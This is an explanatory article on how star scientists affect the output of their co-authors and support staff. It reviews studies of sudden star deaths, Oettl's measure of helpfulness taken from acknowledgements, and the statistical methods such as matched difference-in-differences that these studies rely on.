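# Effects of star scientists on the output of collaborators and support staff

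## Star scientists, their helpers and how influence is measured

A star scientist is a researcher in the far upper tail of output, citations, funding or honours. Stars account for a large share of published research. Economists and sociologists of science study how much stars also raise the output of those around them. A spillover is an effect of one person's work or presence on the output of others. It is called a peer effect when the people involved have similar standing, like professors in one department. Co-authors, students and technicians can also influence the star, as can people in enabling roles, which are jobs whose main product is other people's research.

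If a few researchers produce most of the value in a field, the people who work with or for them gain a share of it, according to *Become an executive assistant for someone doing especially high-impact work*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. A very good assistant takes over administrative work and might make a researcher 10% more productive, which 80,000 Hours equates with having at least a tenth of the researcher's impact. Tanya Singh, who appeared on the 80,000 Hours Podcast as executive assistant to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, freed up hours of his time every week. Donors could not have bought those hours by giving more, because other money already covered Bostrom's salary. However, the 10% figure is a guess, and 80,000 Hours calls its own review of the career "shallow".

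### How unequal scientific output is

In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the publications of chemists listed in *Chemical Abstracts* and of physicists listed in a historical handbook. *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile, 1977) recounts that about 60% of the contributors had made a single contribution, and that the number of people with n contributions was about 1/n² of the number with one. So for every 100 people with one paper, about 25 had two, 11 had three and one had ten. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when, as here, a few people account for much of the total. *Reconceptualizing Stars* (Oettl, 2012) reports that the top 6% of Lotka's physicists wrote more than half of all papers.

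Newer data on output look similar. In *Top performers and top journals*, Kwiek and Roszka (2026) followed 144,314 Polish scientists over thirty years. The most productive tenth in each discipline usually produced between a third and somewhat more than half of all output, weighted by journal prestige. Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite* describes a study of almost 26 million papers, in which the share of all citations going to the most-cited 1% of researchers rose from 14% in 2000 to 21% in 2015.

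There is no agreed threshold for calling a scientist a star. Oettl cites one study that used the top 0.75% of contributors to GenBank, a database of genetic sequences, and another that required publication and citation counts three standard deviations above the mean. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) used seven criteria, including research funding, patents and early-career prizes, to identify 10,349 American life scientists, about 5% of the field. A result about "stars" in one study may therefore apply to people whom another study would have excluded.

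### Three separate questions

Discussions of sharing in a star scientist's impact often confuse three questions: what the star contributes to others' work, what others contribute to the star's work, and how to divide the credit for joint work.

If a researcher writes ten papers a year alone and eleven with an assistant, the assistant's marginal contribution, meaning the team's output with a person minus its output without them, is one paper a year. The star's effect on the assistant is a separate quantity, which could be measured, for instance, by how well the assistant does five years later in another job. Credit is different from both. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price, quoted in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, wanted it split equally among the authors on the byline. Under that rule, an assistant who is not listed would get no credit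 for a paper that would not exist without them.

Evidence on one of these questions does not apply to the others. Stars could greatly increase their co-authors' output while technicians had no effect on the stars' own output, or the reverse.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

The obvious way to look for spillovers is to compare people who work with stars to people who do not, but output and collaboration go together for many reasons. Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, examined 26,876 Brazilian holders of a competitive research fellowship and found a correlation of 0.74 between a scientist's number of papers and number of distinct co-authors, both on a logarithmic scale. A researcher with 1% more papers had, on average, 1.3% more co-authors. This correlation does not prove that collaborators make people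 productive.

Selection alone could produce much of the link between the productivity of star scientists and that of their colleagues. Waldinger (2009) points out in *Peer Effects in Science* that highly productive scientists often choose the same universities, so they may succeed without influencing one another. They also choose each other as co-authors. Of the 10,128 co-authors whom Azoulay and his colleagues compared, 28% belonged to the elite group, although that group made up about 5% of the field.

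A star's co-authors can publish more than their peers even if the star has no effect on their output. In an invented example, a field has one star and 200 other scientists. Half of the 200 are strong and write six papers a year, the other half write two, and nobody's output depends on anyone else's. The star prefers strong co-authors and takes on 30 of them, along with 10 others. These 40 co-authors average five papers a year, while the remaining 160 scientists, 70 of them strong, average 3.75. The co-authors publish a third more only because a larger share of them were strong to begin with.

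Shared resources can also be mistaken for the influence of colleagues. Waldinger gives the example of a new laboratory that the researcher's data do not record. The laboratory raises the output of everyone in the building, so good colleagues appear to have made each other more productive.

A star and a co-author may also improve each other's work, in which case their outputs rise together and the correlation doesn't show who helped whom. Or productivity may lead to collaboration, because productive scientists are visible and attract partners. To see which direction fits better, Frota and colleagues grouped researchers by number of papers and compared their numbers of co-authors, then grouped them by number of co-authors and compared their numbers of papers. When researchers were grouped by papers, the average and spread of co-author numbers rose together in a regular pattern that a simple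 random process reproduces. Paper counts were much less regular when researchers were grouped by co-authors. Frota and colleagues conclude that productivity more plausibly shapes collaboration than the reverse.

The Brazilian study by Frota and colleagues is fairly weak evidence about cause. It used career totals, which don't show whether collaboration or productivity came first, and they call their method "deliberately lightweight". The effect of collaboration on productivity could be clearly distinguished from the reverse effect only in the exact and earth sciences, engineering and biology. Ductor, whose study of economists they cite, found that co-authorship did raise output. Still, the Brazilian data give reason to doubt that a simple correlation between collaboration and productivity measures what collaborators contribute.

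Waldinger also points out that it is hard to decide who someone's peers are. A theoretical physicist may learn from everybody in the department, from the other theorists there, or mainly from a co-author in another city. A study that picks the wrong group may miss a real peer effect.

### Natural experiments and matched controls

Assigning collaborators by lottery would be the cleanest way to measure a star's influence, but universities do not do that. Researchers instead look for natural experiments, which are outside events that change who works with whom for reasons unrelated to their output. Examples include a star's sudden death and the 1933 dismissal of Jewish and "politically unreliable" scholars from German universities, where the scientists who stayed lost colleagues regardless of their own productivity.

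Comparing outcomes before and after an event is not enough to isolate its effect, because other things change at the same time. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) explains the usual solution through a study of the minimum wage. In the early 1990s, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, and David Card and Alan Krueger wanted to know how this affected employment in fast-food restaurants. Because employment changes for many reasons, they compared the change in New Jersey with the change over the same period across the border in eastern Pennsylvania, where the minimum wage had stayed the same. They found no effect on the number of employees. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It subtracts the change in a similar unaffected group from the change in the affected group.

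The same arithmetic applies to scientists. Suppose the star in the invented field dies in the same year that a government funding cut reduces everybody's output by a fifth. The star's co-authors drop from five papers a year to four. In a before-and-after comparison, the whole lost paper would look like an effect of the death. Subtracting the change among the other 160 scientists, who drop from 3.75 papers to 3, removes three quarters of this error. A quarter of a paper remains because that group has a smaller share of strong scientists, who lose more papers when everybody's output falls by a fifth.

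Matched controls deal with the remainder. For each co-author, the researcher picks someone with the same earlier output who never worked with the star. This control group also starts at five papers and also falls to four, the difference is zero, and zero is the right answer. Had the co-authors fallen to 3.8 instead, the estimate would be a loss of 0.2 papers, or 5% of the four they would otherwise have written. (Comparing percentage falls would also repair this particular case, but not one in which the cuts hit strong and weaker scientists unequally.)

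Azoulay and colleagues drew their controls from the co-authors of stars who did not die, so that everyone in the comparison was someone a star had chosen to work with. They matched co-authors on career age, earlier output, the number of papers written with the star, the time since the first and last of those papers, and how often other scientists had cited the star. Matching on timing matters because collaborations may grow, peak and fade on their own, and a comparison that ignored this would mistake ordinary fading for an effect of the death. They found a match for 96% of the co-authors whose star had died.

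Matching cannot guarantee that the two groups would have continued to follow similar trends after the event, although similar trends beforehand make this plausible. The elite group's co-authors made up 65% of the field, and a prominent scientist's death may affect people who never wrote a paper with them, including the controls. Azoulay and colleagues checked for this by dropping pairs of affected and control scientists who were close to each other in the co-author network.

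Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens showed in the 1990s that a natural experiment gives the effect only for the people whose behaviour it changed. A study of deaths therefore measures what established co-authors lose when a star dies. The gain to a newcomer from joining a star, which is what most career advice is about, could be larger or smaller.

### What a count of papers leaves out

Most studies measure output by publications. Since papers differ greatly in importance, researchers usually prefer quality-adjusted publications, a count that weights each paper by its citations or its journal. Azoulay and colleagues multiply each paper by its journal's impact factor, which reflects how often other authors cite the journal's average article. A paper in a journal with a factor of ten counts as much as five papers in a journal with a factor of two. They acknowledge that this method gives a forgotten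 article and a famous one the same weight if both appeared in the same journal.

The choice of weights can also change the results. Kwiek and Roszka rank journals from zero to one and raise the rank to the power of 2.5, so a paper in a journal ranked 0.9 counts more than four times as much as one in a journal ranked 0.5. With the plain ranks, it would count less than twice as much. Scientists outside the study's top tenth wrote the majority of papers in a simple count.

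Under full counting, every author of a joint paper receives credit for a whole paper. Under fractional counting, as Nielsen and Andersen define it in the data behind the Aarhus figures, each article's score is divided by its number of authors. The difference is noticeable but not huge. In *Quantity and/or Quality*, the most productive 6.3% of authors accounted for 53% of the most-cited 1% of papers under full counting and 46.8% under fractional counting. Papers written with the star are a bigger problem for measuring spillovers, because they stop when the star dies and a co-author's count falls even if that person works as well as ever. Oettl therefore counts only the papers that co-authors wrote without the star, and Azoulay and colleagues report results both with and without the joint ones.

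The largest gap concerns people who are never named in a byline. Ross, Glennon and colleagues (2022), in *Women are credited less in science than men*, used university payroll records to reconstruct 9,778 American research teams with 128,859 members, and checked who appeared as an author or inventor over about three years. Research staff made up 35% of the members, but only 8.6% of them were named, compared with 45.7% of faculty. Bylines can also include people who contributed little. In *The person in power told me to*, a survey of 1,336 European PhD students, 28% reported having let a supervisor or another powerful person become co-author of a paper without a significant contribution. Students may not see everything a supervisor does, but some of a star's measured output is probably other people's work.

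These gaps especially limit what the data can show about helpers. Azoulay and colleagues identified co-authors from a register of medical school faculty, many of whom ran their own laboratories. The data include former students and postdocs only if they went on to faculty posts, and exclude technicians and assistants who stayed in those jobs.

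## What collaborators lose when a star scientist dies

When an eminent life scientist dies suddenly, the scientist's co-authors publish about 8% less than they otherwise would, and their output does not recover. Azoulay and colleagues estimated this by following the co-authors of 112 American stars who died while still active in research. Later researchers have largely copied their design.

### The stars and their co-authors

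The 112 came from an elite group of 10,349 scientists who each met at least one of seven criteria. Four concern a whole career: funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, in the top 5% over a decade; a place among the 250 most-cited researchers in a broad field; at least 17 patents; or membership of the National Academy of Sciences. The other three bring in younger scientists: an NIH MERIT award, which extends the grants of investigators with top-scoring applications; an appointment as a Howard Hughes Medical Investigator; or any of five early-career prizes.

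Azoulay and colleagues then found 248 members of this group who had died between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger, while still publishing or winning grants. They used obituaries, and in ten cases asked former collaborators, to work out who had died suddenly. They dropped the other 136, most of whom had died of cancer, because their colleagues could have seen the death coming. Heart attacks were the most common cause of death among the remaining 112. Others died in plane crashes or scuba-diving accidents, and three were murdered. The average star died at 57, after publishing 140 papers and receiving nearly $11 million in NIH grants.

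To find the co-authors, they compared the names on the stars' papers with a register of 230,000 medical school faculty. Many names dropped out at this step. For example, the papers of Jeffrey Isner, a gene therapy pioneer at Tufts University who died of a heart attack in 2001, produced 355 matches, but only 177 pointed to a single identifiable person. They kept only those 177. Across all the stars, 5,267 co-authors remained, or 47 per star.

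The register omits scientists at places such as MIT, Berkeley and the Salk Institute. It also leaves out support staff and many trainees, so the results cover spillovers between laboratories but not what happened inside the star's own laboratory.

The median co-author had written only one paper with the star, and on average the last joint paper was nine years old when the star died. Only 12% of the co-authors worked at the star's institution. It is a little surprising that a star's death had any measurable effect on co-authors with such weak ties.

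### From matched pairs to a percentage

To choose the controls, Azoulay and colleagues divided six characteristics into bands and sorted the co-authors into the resulting 51,200 cells. For instance, they grouped the year of a co-author's degree into three-year bands, and the number of papers written with the star into bands of one or two, three to nine, and ten or more. For each co-author of a dead star, they then randomly picked a co-author of a living star from the same cell, without using anyone as a control twice.

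Finer cells would have made the pairs more alike but left more people without a match. Adding just one yes-or-no characteristic would have cut the match rate from 96% to about 70%. The coarser matching seems to have worked well enough. In the year of the death, the co-authors of dead stars averaged 19.1 quality-adjusted publications and the controls 18.3. The two groups also overlapped with their stars in subject matter to about the same degree, though this was not one of the six characteristics used for matching.

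The regression that turns these pairs into a percentage is

E[yⱼₜ] = exp(β₀ + β₁ · AfterDeathᵢₜ + f(Ageⱼₜ) + δₜ + γᵢⱼ)

where i is the star, j the co-author and t the year.

- E[yⱼₜ] is the co-author's expected number of quality-adjusted publications in that year.
- AfterDeathᵢₜ is 0 up to and including the year in which the star dies and 1 in every later year. For the controls it is always 0.
- f(Ageⱼₜ) stands for 17 career-age bands, each with its own effect, because scientists publish more at some stages of a career than at others.
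- δₜ is a separate effect for each calendar year, which captures anything that happened to everybody at once, like a change in the NIH budget.
- γᵢⱼ is a constant for each pair of star and co-author. It absorbs whatever stays the same over time, such as talent or training, so the regression compares each co-author with the same person's earlier record.
- β₀ is an overall constant, and β₁ is the number of interest.

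Because β₁ is inside an exponential, the death multiplies a co-author's expected output by e to the power β₁, whether that output was two papers or twenty. The model also allows for zeros, which matters because the co-authors published nothing in about a quarter of the years.

### The size and timing of the loss

With the control group, the estimate of β₁ was −0.086. Since e^−0.086 is 0.918, co-authors lost an estimated 8.2% of their quality-adjusted output. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate could vary by chance, was 0.025, so the loss was plausibly between about 4% and 13%. Without the control group, the estimated loss was 8.8%.

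The 8.2% loss is modest for any one person. For an average co-author, it amounts to about 1.6 quality-adjusted publications a year, or one article in a journal with an impact factor of 1.6.

Some of this loss comes from the end of joint papers with the star. When Azoulay and colleagues counted only papers written without the star, the coefficient shrank to −0.054, a 5.3% fall in output, with a plausible range from just under 1% to nearly 10%. This estimate measures spillovers better than the one that includes joint papers, but it is less certain.

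The gap between the two groups widened gradually after the death, became statistically significant after three to four years, and showed no sign of closing in the fifteen years that the researchers plotted. To explain the delay, they suggest that co-authors may take time to use up the star's last ideas, and that they may not feel the star's absence until their next grant application, since NIH grants usually run for three to five years. Grief would probably cause a sharp drop at first and a recovery later.

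The decline extended to highly cited papers. Citation data for individual articles were available for the 2,852 co-authors and controls who were themselves in the elite group. Their total number of papers fell by 6.6%, while their papers in the most-cited 1% fell by 15%.

### Adding up the losses

A loss of 5% or 8% per person adds up because a star has many co-authors. If each of 47 co-authors loses 8.2% of their output, the death removes as much output each year as 3.9 average co-authors produce (47 × 0.082 = 3.9). At 5.3%, the figure is 2.5. For the median star, who had 37 co-authors, the figures are 3.0 and 2.0.

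The average star had written 140 papers by the time of death and the average co-author 88, so a star had produced roughly as much as 1.6 co-authors. This comparison is crude, because the stars were about eight years older and the counts ignore quality. On these numbers, a star's effect on other people's output could be larger than the star's own output.

That sum is right only if every co-author loses the same percentage, or at least if those who publish a lot do not lose systematically less. The losses also have to be separate, and they probably are not. Under full counting, one missing paper that four of the star's co-authors would have written together counts as four missing papers. This inflates both totals, and the 3.9 more than the 2.5, because papers with the star often had other faculty authors too.

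The sum also treats lost output as lost to science. Grants that the co-authors fail to win go to someone else, and outsiders may move into the field: according to PBS's *Does science advance one funeral at a time*, their articles fully offset the decline in collaborators' articles within five years in a later study of 452 stars. (In that study collaborators' articles fell by about 40%. The figure covers only articles in the dead star's own subfields, so it isn't comparable with the 8.2%, which covers everything a co-author publishes.)

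One omission works in the other direction, because the figure of 47 excludes everyone whose name was ambiguous or who was not on the register. Ambiguous names alone made up half of Isner's matches. The total could easily be twice or half as large, but it is unlikely to be trivial unless the 5.3% is a fluke.

### Missing skills, missing contacts or missing ideas

Output may have fallen because the star supplied skills that the team could not replace, access to money and contacts, or ideas. Each explanation predicts that a different group of co-authors lost the most. To compare groups, Azoulay and colleagues multiplied AfterDeath by another variable, such as whether the co-author worked at the star's institution. The coefficient on this product is negative if the group lost more than the other co-authors and positive if it lost less.

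| Group | Loss in the group | Loss in the comparison group | Difference in coefficients (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–9 papers with the star (against 1–2) | 11.3% | 7.3% | −0.044 (0.041) |
| 10 or more papers with the star (against 1–2) | 9.7% | 7.3% | −0.026 (0.068) |
| Joint paper in the last three years | 10.3% | 8.3% | −0.022 (0.038) |
| Star central in the co-author network | 9.3% | 6.5% | −0.031 (0.046) |
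| Former trainee of the star | 3.0% | 8.2% | +0.056 (0.069) |
| Same institution as the star | 4.9% | 8.8% | +0.042 (0.043) |
| High subject overlap with the star | 16.6% | 6.5% | −0.115 (0.059), significant at 5% |
| "Accidental" co-author | none (1% gain) | 9.0% | +0.104 (0.060), significant at 10% |
| Star in the top quarter for citations | 11.0% | 3.3% | −0.082 (0.047), significant at 10% |
| Star in the top quarter for NIH funding | 9.2% | 6.8% | −0.026 (0.050) |

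**Skills.** If collaborators lost output because their teams lacked the star's skills, those in the middle of a project with the star should have lost the most. Frequent and recent collaborators did lose somewhat more, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Interrupted projects can hardly explain why co-authors without a recent joint paper lost 7.1% of the output they produced independently of the star (the study's text gives 8.25%, which does not match the coefficient of −0.074 in its table).

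The closest collaborators seem to have found substitutes. Their papers with other people rose by about 6%, an imprecise estimate, which made up for part of what they lost. This group is small, around 5% of the pairs, and the data are compatible with close collaborators ending up with anywhere from 15% less output than casual ones to 11% more. So missing skills may well have hurt some teams, but they can't account for the whole effect.

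**Funding and contacts.** A well-connected star might steer grants towards collaborators or introduce them to useful people. Azoulay and colleagues found no evidence that co-authors lost more when the star had recently sat on an NIH review panel (+0.042, standard error 0.064), but only five of the 112 stars had done so, so the test had little power to detect an effect. The loss also did not vary significantly with how many of the star's other collaborators were panel members, how much NIH money the star had, or how central the star was among elite scientists. Centrality here means the share of the shortest co-authorship chains between other scientists that run through the star.

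Former trainees, who might depend on a mentor's patronage, appear to have lost less than other co-authors. MIT News, covering a 2008 draft, had suggested that a former trainee might lose twice as much as a collaborator who worked further from the star's subject. The estimates in the later tables point the other way but are too imprecise to settle the question.

Co-authors won about 9% fewer grants after the death, though this drop is significant only at the 10% level. Their chance of winning at least one grant in a given year fell by one percentage point, which the study describes as "quite small". But co-authors won a new grant in only about 13% of years, so one point is roughly 8% of the usual rate, in line with the fall in publications. The data do not show whether the loss of funding caused the fall in publications or resulted from it.

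*Stars and Brokers* (Mohnen, 2022) provides better evidence that contacts matter. It measured how much a medical scientist depended on a particular co-author for access to more distant scientists in the network. After a star died, co-authors whose dependence on the star was one standard deviation higher published 10% fewer papers a year. This may be consistent with the weak result for centrality, because a star can be central to the whole field while a given co-author knows the same people through someone else. Mohnen then applied the measure to research topics and attributed much of the difference to lost access to what those distant scientists knew, which would mean that contacts matter mostly as a route to knowledge.

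**Ideas.** The clearest difference in the table is for subject overlap. The National Library of Medicine tags every biomedical article with terms from a list of about 25,000. Azoulay and colleagues took the terms on each co-author's papers from the five years before the star's death, leaving out joint papers, and calculated what share also appeared on the star's papers. They illustrate this with Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally, rivals who shared a Nobel Prize in 1977 for work on brain hormones. Guillemin's papers carried 220 different terms, of which 147 (67%) were also on Schally's. Only 28% of Schally's terms were on Guillemin's papers, because Schally worked on many more topics.

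The coefficients in the study's table imply that the quarter of co-authors with the highest overlap lost 16.6% in total, against 6.5% for other co-authors. The coefficient for other co-authors is −0.067, and the high-overlap group has a further −0.115, which makes −0.182 in total. Converted in the same way as the main result, −0.115 is an additional loss of 10.9%. The study's text gives the high-overlap group's loss as 12.2%, presumably because +0.115 was converted instead.

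Two other results fit the same explanation. Co-authors of heavily cited stars lost 11.0%, compared with 3.3% for co-authors of other stars, while a star's funding made little difference. "Accidental" co-authors, who only ever appeared with the star in the middle of a long author list and may hardly have known the star, lost nothing. Ideas seem to spread most easily between people who work on the same problems and have had some real contact.

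"The big surprise is that geographic proximity to the superstar wasn't a factor," Azoulay told MIT News. However, a nearby colleague who loses a source of ideas may also inherit laboratory space or get extra help from a university that wants to limit the damage. These gains could offset a larger loss among nearby colleagues, leaving no measured difference between them and collaborators farther away.

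The statistical evidence for ideas is limited. Of the twelve such comparisons in the main tables, counting the two on review panels, one is significant at the 5% level and two more at the 10% level. If there were no real differences, about one of the twelve would still pass the 10% test by chance. The overlap result weakens to the 10% level in one of the alternative regressions, and when the researchers split the sample into four levels of overlap, they could not show that the levels differed.

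They call their own case "circumstantial", which seems right. They admit that they cannot rule out the stars' influence over journals. A star who edits a journal, or can influence someone who does, would be most useful to people in the same subject, and heavily cited stars probably have more of this influence. They also have no data on how much advice each star gave.

### Who was most exposed

Output fell by 15.3% for the 28% of co-authors who had never worked with any other member of the elite group, roughly twice the 7.4% fall for the rest. The loss was not visibly smaller for co-authors who had their own NIH grant.

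Co-authors who were themselves eminent lost no output on average when a star died. This group, made up of members of the National Academy of Sciences, Howard Hughes investigators and holders of MERIT awards, was 8.5% of the sample, and its difference from other co-authors is significant at the 1% level. The loss also shrank with the co-author's career age and was no longer distinguishable from zero after 25 years. So the spillover ran mainly from the very eminent to established but less distinguished scientists, which is not a peer effect in the strict sense.

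### Checks on the design

As a placebo test, Azoulay and colleagues gave the controls invented dates of death for their living stars and reran the regression 500 times. The average effect was almost exactly zero. Leaving out the seven stars with the most co-authors barely changed the main result. Keeping only scientists at least three steps apart in the co-author network raised the estimated loss slightly, to 9.2%, as one would expect if the deaths had also reduced some controls' output.

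Other choices moved the estimate more. Allowing for the star's age reduced the loss to 6.4%. Restricting the sample to stars who died at 60 or younger raised it to 10.7%. In a separate group of stars who died at 75 or older, the loss was about 5% and not significant. Azoulay and colleagues reported a decline of 8 to 18% in a 2007 draft, which used 137 stars, and 5 to 8% in the version they published in 2010. The estimated effect is a loss in each case, but its exact size depends on which deaths one includes.

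After the 136 deaths that colleagues could have anticipated, co-authors' output fell by only 3.7%, significant at the 10% level, and their output without the star did not fall at all. If a star's ideas are irreplaceable, a year's warning should not make that much difference. The study's explanation is that co-authors, and perhaps the star, prepared for the death, for instance by finding new collaborators early. That is plausible, and it would mean that people can replace part of what a star gives them if they have time. But the difference between the estimated effects of sudden and expected deaths is only about one and a half standard errors, so it may be chance. In that case, the true effect of either kind of death is probably somewhat below 8%.

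### A newer study of the same kind

Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, applied the design to 63 life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008 and to 9,263 pairs of star and co-author. They measured the distance between two researchers by the journals in which each had published, treating the two as close if those journals cite the same literature. They compared close, intermediate and distant co-authors with each other, without a control group of people whose star had lived, so the study is more informative about who loses most than about the overall loss.

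The closest 40% of co-authors lost about 18% of their quality-adjusted output relative to the middle group, which had no significant loss. This is consistent with the earlier result on subject overlap, and it holds when joint papers with the star are left out.

Among the most distant 15% of co-authors, the number of papers written fell by 13.5% relative to the middle group, but quality-adjusted output held up. Si and Wang suggest that a distant partner supplies expertise that is hard to find elsewhere. A biologist who relied on one particular statistician, for example, might write fewer papers without that person but still write the best ones. If so, missing skills matter more than the 2010 results implied, at least for pairs from different fields. The evidence for this is weaker than for close co-authors. Si and Wang drew the boundaries between the groups after looking at the pattern in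 the data (other boundaries gave similar results), and a formal test did not confirm that losses are larger at both ends than in the middle.

They also looked again at co-authors from the star's own institution. Close colleagues had no significant loss relative to the middle group, while distant ones had a loss of 28% to 37%, depending on the measure. This supports the suspicion that the earlier finding of no difference hid opposite effects. A close colleague may have been competing with the star for space, students and internal grants, and now gets them. But there were only about 190 distant pairs at the same institution, so the estimated size of their loss is unreliable on its own.

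The two studies disagree about eminent co-authors. Si and Wang found that the most-cited tenth of co-authors did 11 to 17% worse than others after the death, whereas the most decorated co-authors in the earlier study were unaffected. This may be partly because people picked for an exceptional record tend to fall back towards the average anyway, as Si and Wang point out. The earlier study had controls with similar records, which should remove most of that problem.

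Si and Wang also used newer versions of difference-in-differences, which deal with a weakness of the older regressions. Suppose one star dies in 1996 and another in 2004. An ordinary regression uses the first star's co-authors as part of the comparison group for the second star's, even though their output is still falling because of the earlier death. This makes the second group's loss look too small. Azoulay and colleagues had already noticed this problem, which was one of their reasons for adding co-authors of living stars to the comparison group.

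A method by Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess avoids the problem by using only observations from before a death to predict what each co-author would have published without it. With this method, Si and Wang found significant losses on all four of their measures of output and no sign that the co-authors' output was already declining. Two other new estimators also showed losses, but both showed some significant differences before the deaths, which Si and Wang attribute to fitting linear models to very skewed counts.

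The newer methods confirm that co-authors lose output when a star dies, but the sizes of their estimates are hard to take at face value. With the Borusyak method, the estimated loss ten years after a death is 1.49 papers a year, nearly half of the 3.3 papers that the average co-author published in the year of the death. The method also uses a linear model, and it produced an odd long-run gain for distant co-authors that disappeared in a model designed for counts. These estimates are therefore not a good reason to replace the 5 to 8% with a larger number.

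## Help and reputation as separate channels of influence

Azoulay and colleagues had no record of how much advice each star gave. Oettl found a partial substitute in the acknowledgements of scientific papers, where authors name people who helped but were not co-authors. In a typical example from 1965, the authors thank two researchers at the Sloan-Kettering Institute for their "suggestions and encouragement" and a Mrs Patricia Hubertus for technical assistance. Oettl used software to extract the names from 50,541 articles that *The Journal of Immunology* published between 1950 and 2007, and counted how often each immunologist appeared.

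### Four types of scientist

In Oettl's study, immunologists count as highly productive if they ranked in the top 5% for citations in any year and in the top 5% for quality-adjusted publications in any year. The bar for helpfulness is lower, at one year in the top 20% for acknowledgements. In 1995, three acknowledgements in the journal were enough to meet it.

An all-star is both highly productive and highly helpful. A lone wolf is highly productive but not unusually helpful, a maven is highly helpful but not unusually productive, and a nonstar is neither. Despite the name, lone wolves in the sample had about 80 co-authors each, slightly more than the all-stars. Measuring helpfulness separately from productivity adds information, since the correlation between acknowledgements and citations among immunologists in 1995 was only 0.17.

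Oettl then looked for immunologists who had died between 1978 and 2008 and found 360. He dropped those with common surnames, whom the data might confuse with namesakes, and those who had been publishing for more than 50 years. For 149 of the remaining 161, he found a living immunologist with a similar career to serve as a control. The regression resembles the one that Azoulay and colleagues used, with separate terms for the types:

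E[y] = exp(β₁ · Death + β₂ · Death × AllStar + β₃ · Death × LoneWolf + β₄ · Death × Maven + controls)

Here y is a co-author's quality-adjusted publications in a year, excluding joint papers with the deceased or the control. β₁ is the change in y after a nonstar dies, and the other three coefficients measure how much that change differs when the deceased was an all-star, a lone wolf or a maven.

| Type | Deaths | Average papers | Average career thanks in the journal | Co-authors' output, relative to a nonstar's death |
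|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-star | 35 | 83 | 11.5 | 16% lower |
| Maven | 28 | 28 | 3.3 | 14% lower |
| Lone wolf | 17 | 59 | 1.9 | no distinguishable difference |
| Nonstar | 69 | 23 | 0.4 | (baseline) |

A nonstar's death had no clear effect on co-authors' quality-adjusted output (−0.044, standard error 0.045). The coefficient was −0.175 for all-stars, −0.153 for mavens and 0.077 (standard error 0.069) for lone wolves. Mavens therefore seem to have mattered more to their co-authors than lone wolves did, despite having written half as many papers. When Oettl entered helpfulness and productivity as separate variables, co-authors' output fell 19% more after the death of a helpful scientist, and the scientist's productivity made no measurable difference.

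The 8.2% loss that Azoulay and colleagues found may therefore be an average over very different stars. When Oettl's all-stars and lone wolves are combined, the loss is similar, at 12%. When they are separated, co-authors of deceased all-stars lost 20% compared with co-authors of living all-stars, whereas co-authors of deceased lone wolves gained 12%. Oettl suggests that a lone wolf's death may free up the co-authors' time. The result for mavens is less secure than it appears in the table, because their co-authors lost only 10% in the separate comparison, and that loss is significant only at the 10% level.

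The types differed mainly in their effect on the quality of co-authors' work. Co-authors of nonstars wrote about 12% fewer papers after the death, and co-authors of all-stars and mavens lost only slightly more, a difference that could easily be chance. But relative to a nonstar's death, citations to co-authors' later work dropped 22% after an all-star's death and 27% after a maven's. This makes sense if helpful colleagues mainly improve papers that their co-authors would have written anyway.

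### Help that is hard to replace

Oettl also sorted the acknowledgements by keyword into four kinds of help and ran a separate regression for each. Each loss below is in addition to the loss that followed the death of a scientist who did not stand out for that kind of help.

| Kind of help | Typical keywords | Additional loss | Coefficient (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | discussion, advice, criticism | 15% | −0.168 (0.054) |
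| Tests and tools | analysis, technique, expertise | 14% | −0.156 (0.081), significant only at 10% |
| Materials | cells, reagents, antibodies | 10% | −0.106 (0.052) |
| Technical | laboratory assistance, "excellent assistance" | 4% | −0.045 (0.074), not significant |

Oettl's explanation is that a scientist's death hurts co-authors most when the scientist's help was hard to replace and its benefits did not last. Many people can do routine technical work, so a co-author who loses that help can find it elsewhere. A co-author who loses a supplier of mice or reagents has to negotiate with a new one, but the loss should end once the new supplier delivers. Good criticism is harder to replace, and comments on one paper may be of little use for the next.

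The fall in co-authors' output after a colleague's death measures only the benefits they could neither keep nor replace, which may be much less than the full value of the colleague's help. If a colleague had taught a laboratory a method that permanently raised its output by a tenth, output would not fall when the colleague died, and Oettl's design would assign the lesson a value of zero.

The small estimate for technical support suggests that someone else could usually have done the work about as well. This matters for career choice because a worker's contribution should be compared with what a replacement would have done in the same job. But the evidence is thin. Authors had thanked the average deceased immunologist for technical help only 0.13 times over a career, compared with 1.72 times for conceptual help. The gap of 0.123 between the two coefficients is also not large relative to the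 standard errors of 0.054 and 0.074.

The study also covers immunologists who published papers and received obituaries in the field's journals or newsletter. Career technicians such as Patricia Hubertus would rarely qualify, so measuring their contribution requires data on laboratory staff.

### Whom authors thank

Acknowledgements are an imperfect measure of help. *Attribution of credit in acknowledgements* describes them as voluntary and governed by largely unwritten norms. An author can leave out someone who helped a great deal or add someone who barely helped.

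Some help never appears in a paper's acknowledgements because it earns authorship instead. *Dissecting the Gender Divide* (Kusumegi, Acuña and Sano, 2025) studied 19,885 papers from PLOS journals, which state what each author contributed. Among scholars who had worked on both investigation and analysis, highly cited ones were more likely to be authors than little-cited ones. Some lone wolves may therefore have been more helpful than the acknowledgements they received suggest.

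Oettl reasons that such people should often appear in the middle of author lists, since the first and last places normally go to the project leader and the head of the laboratory. Lone wolves held 38.5% of their authorships in the middle, compared with 32.8% for all-stars and 42.2% for mavens, but neither group differs significantly from the lone wolves. This comparison tells us little. There is better evidence in the fact that co-authors did not lose output when a lone wolf died, so any hidden help was probably either small or easy to replace.

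Authors may thank powerful people who did little. Berg and Faria (2008), in *Negatively correlated author seniority and the number of acknowledged people*, found that junior economists thank more colleagues than senior ones do. They might be using well-known names to make a paper look better, but they may also need more advice. Paul-Hus, Mongeon and colleagues (2020), in *Who are the acknowledgees?*, analysed 878,250 mentions and found that the people thanked who had publications of their own tended to rank higher in the academic hierarchy than authors in general. Authors might be thanking them for their status, but senior researchers also often have more help to offer.

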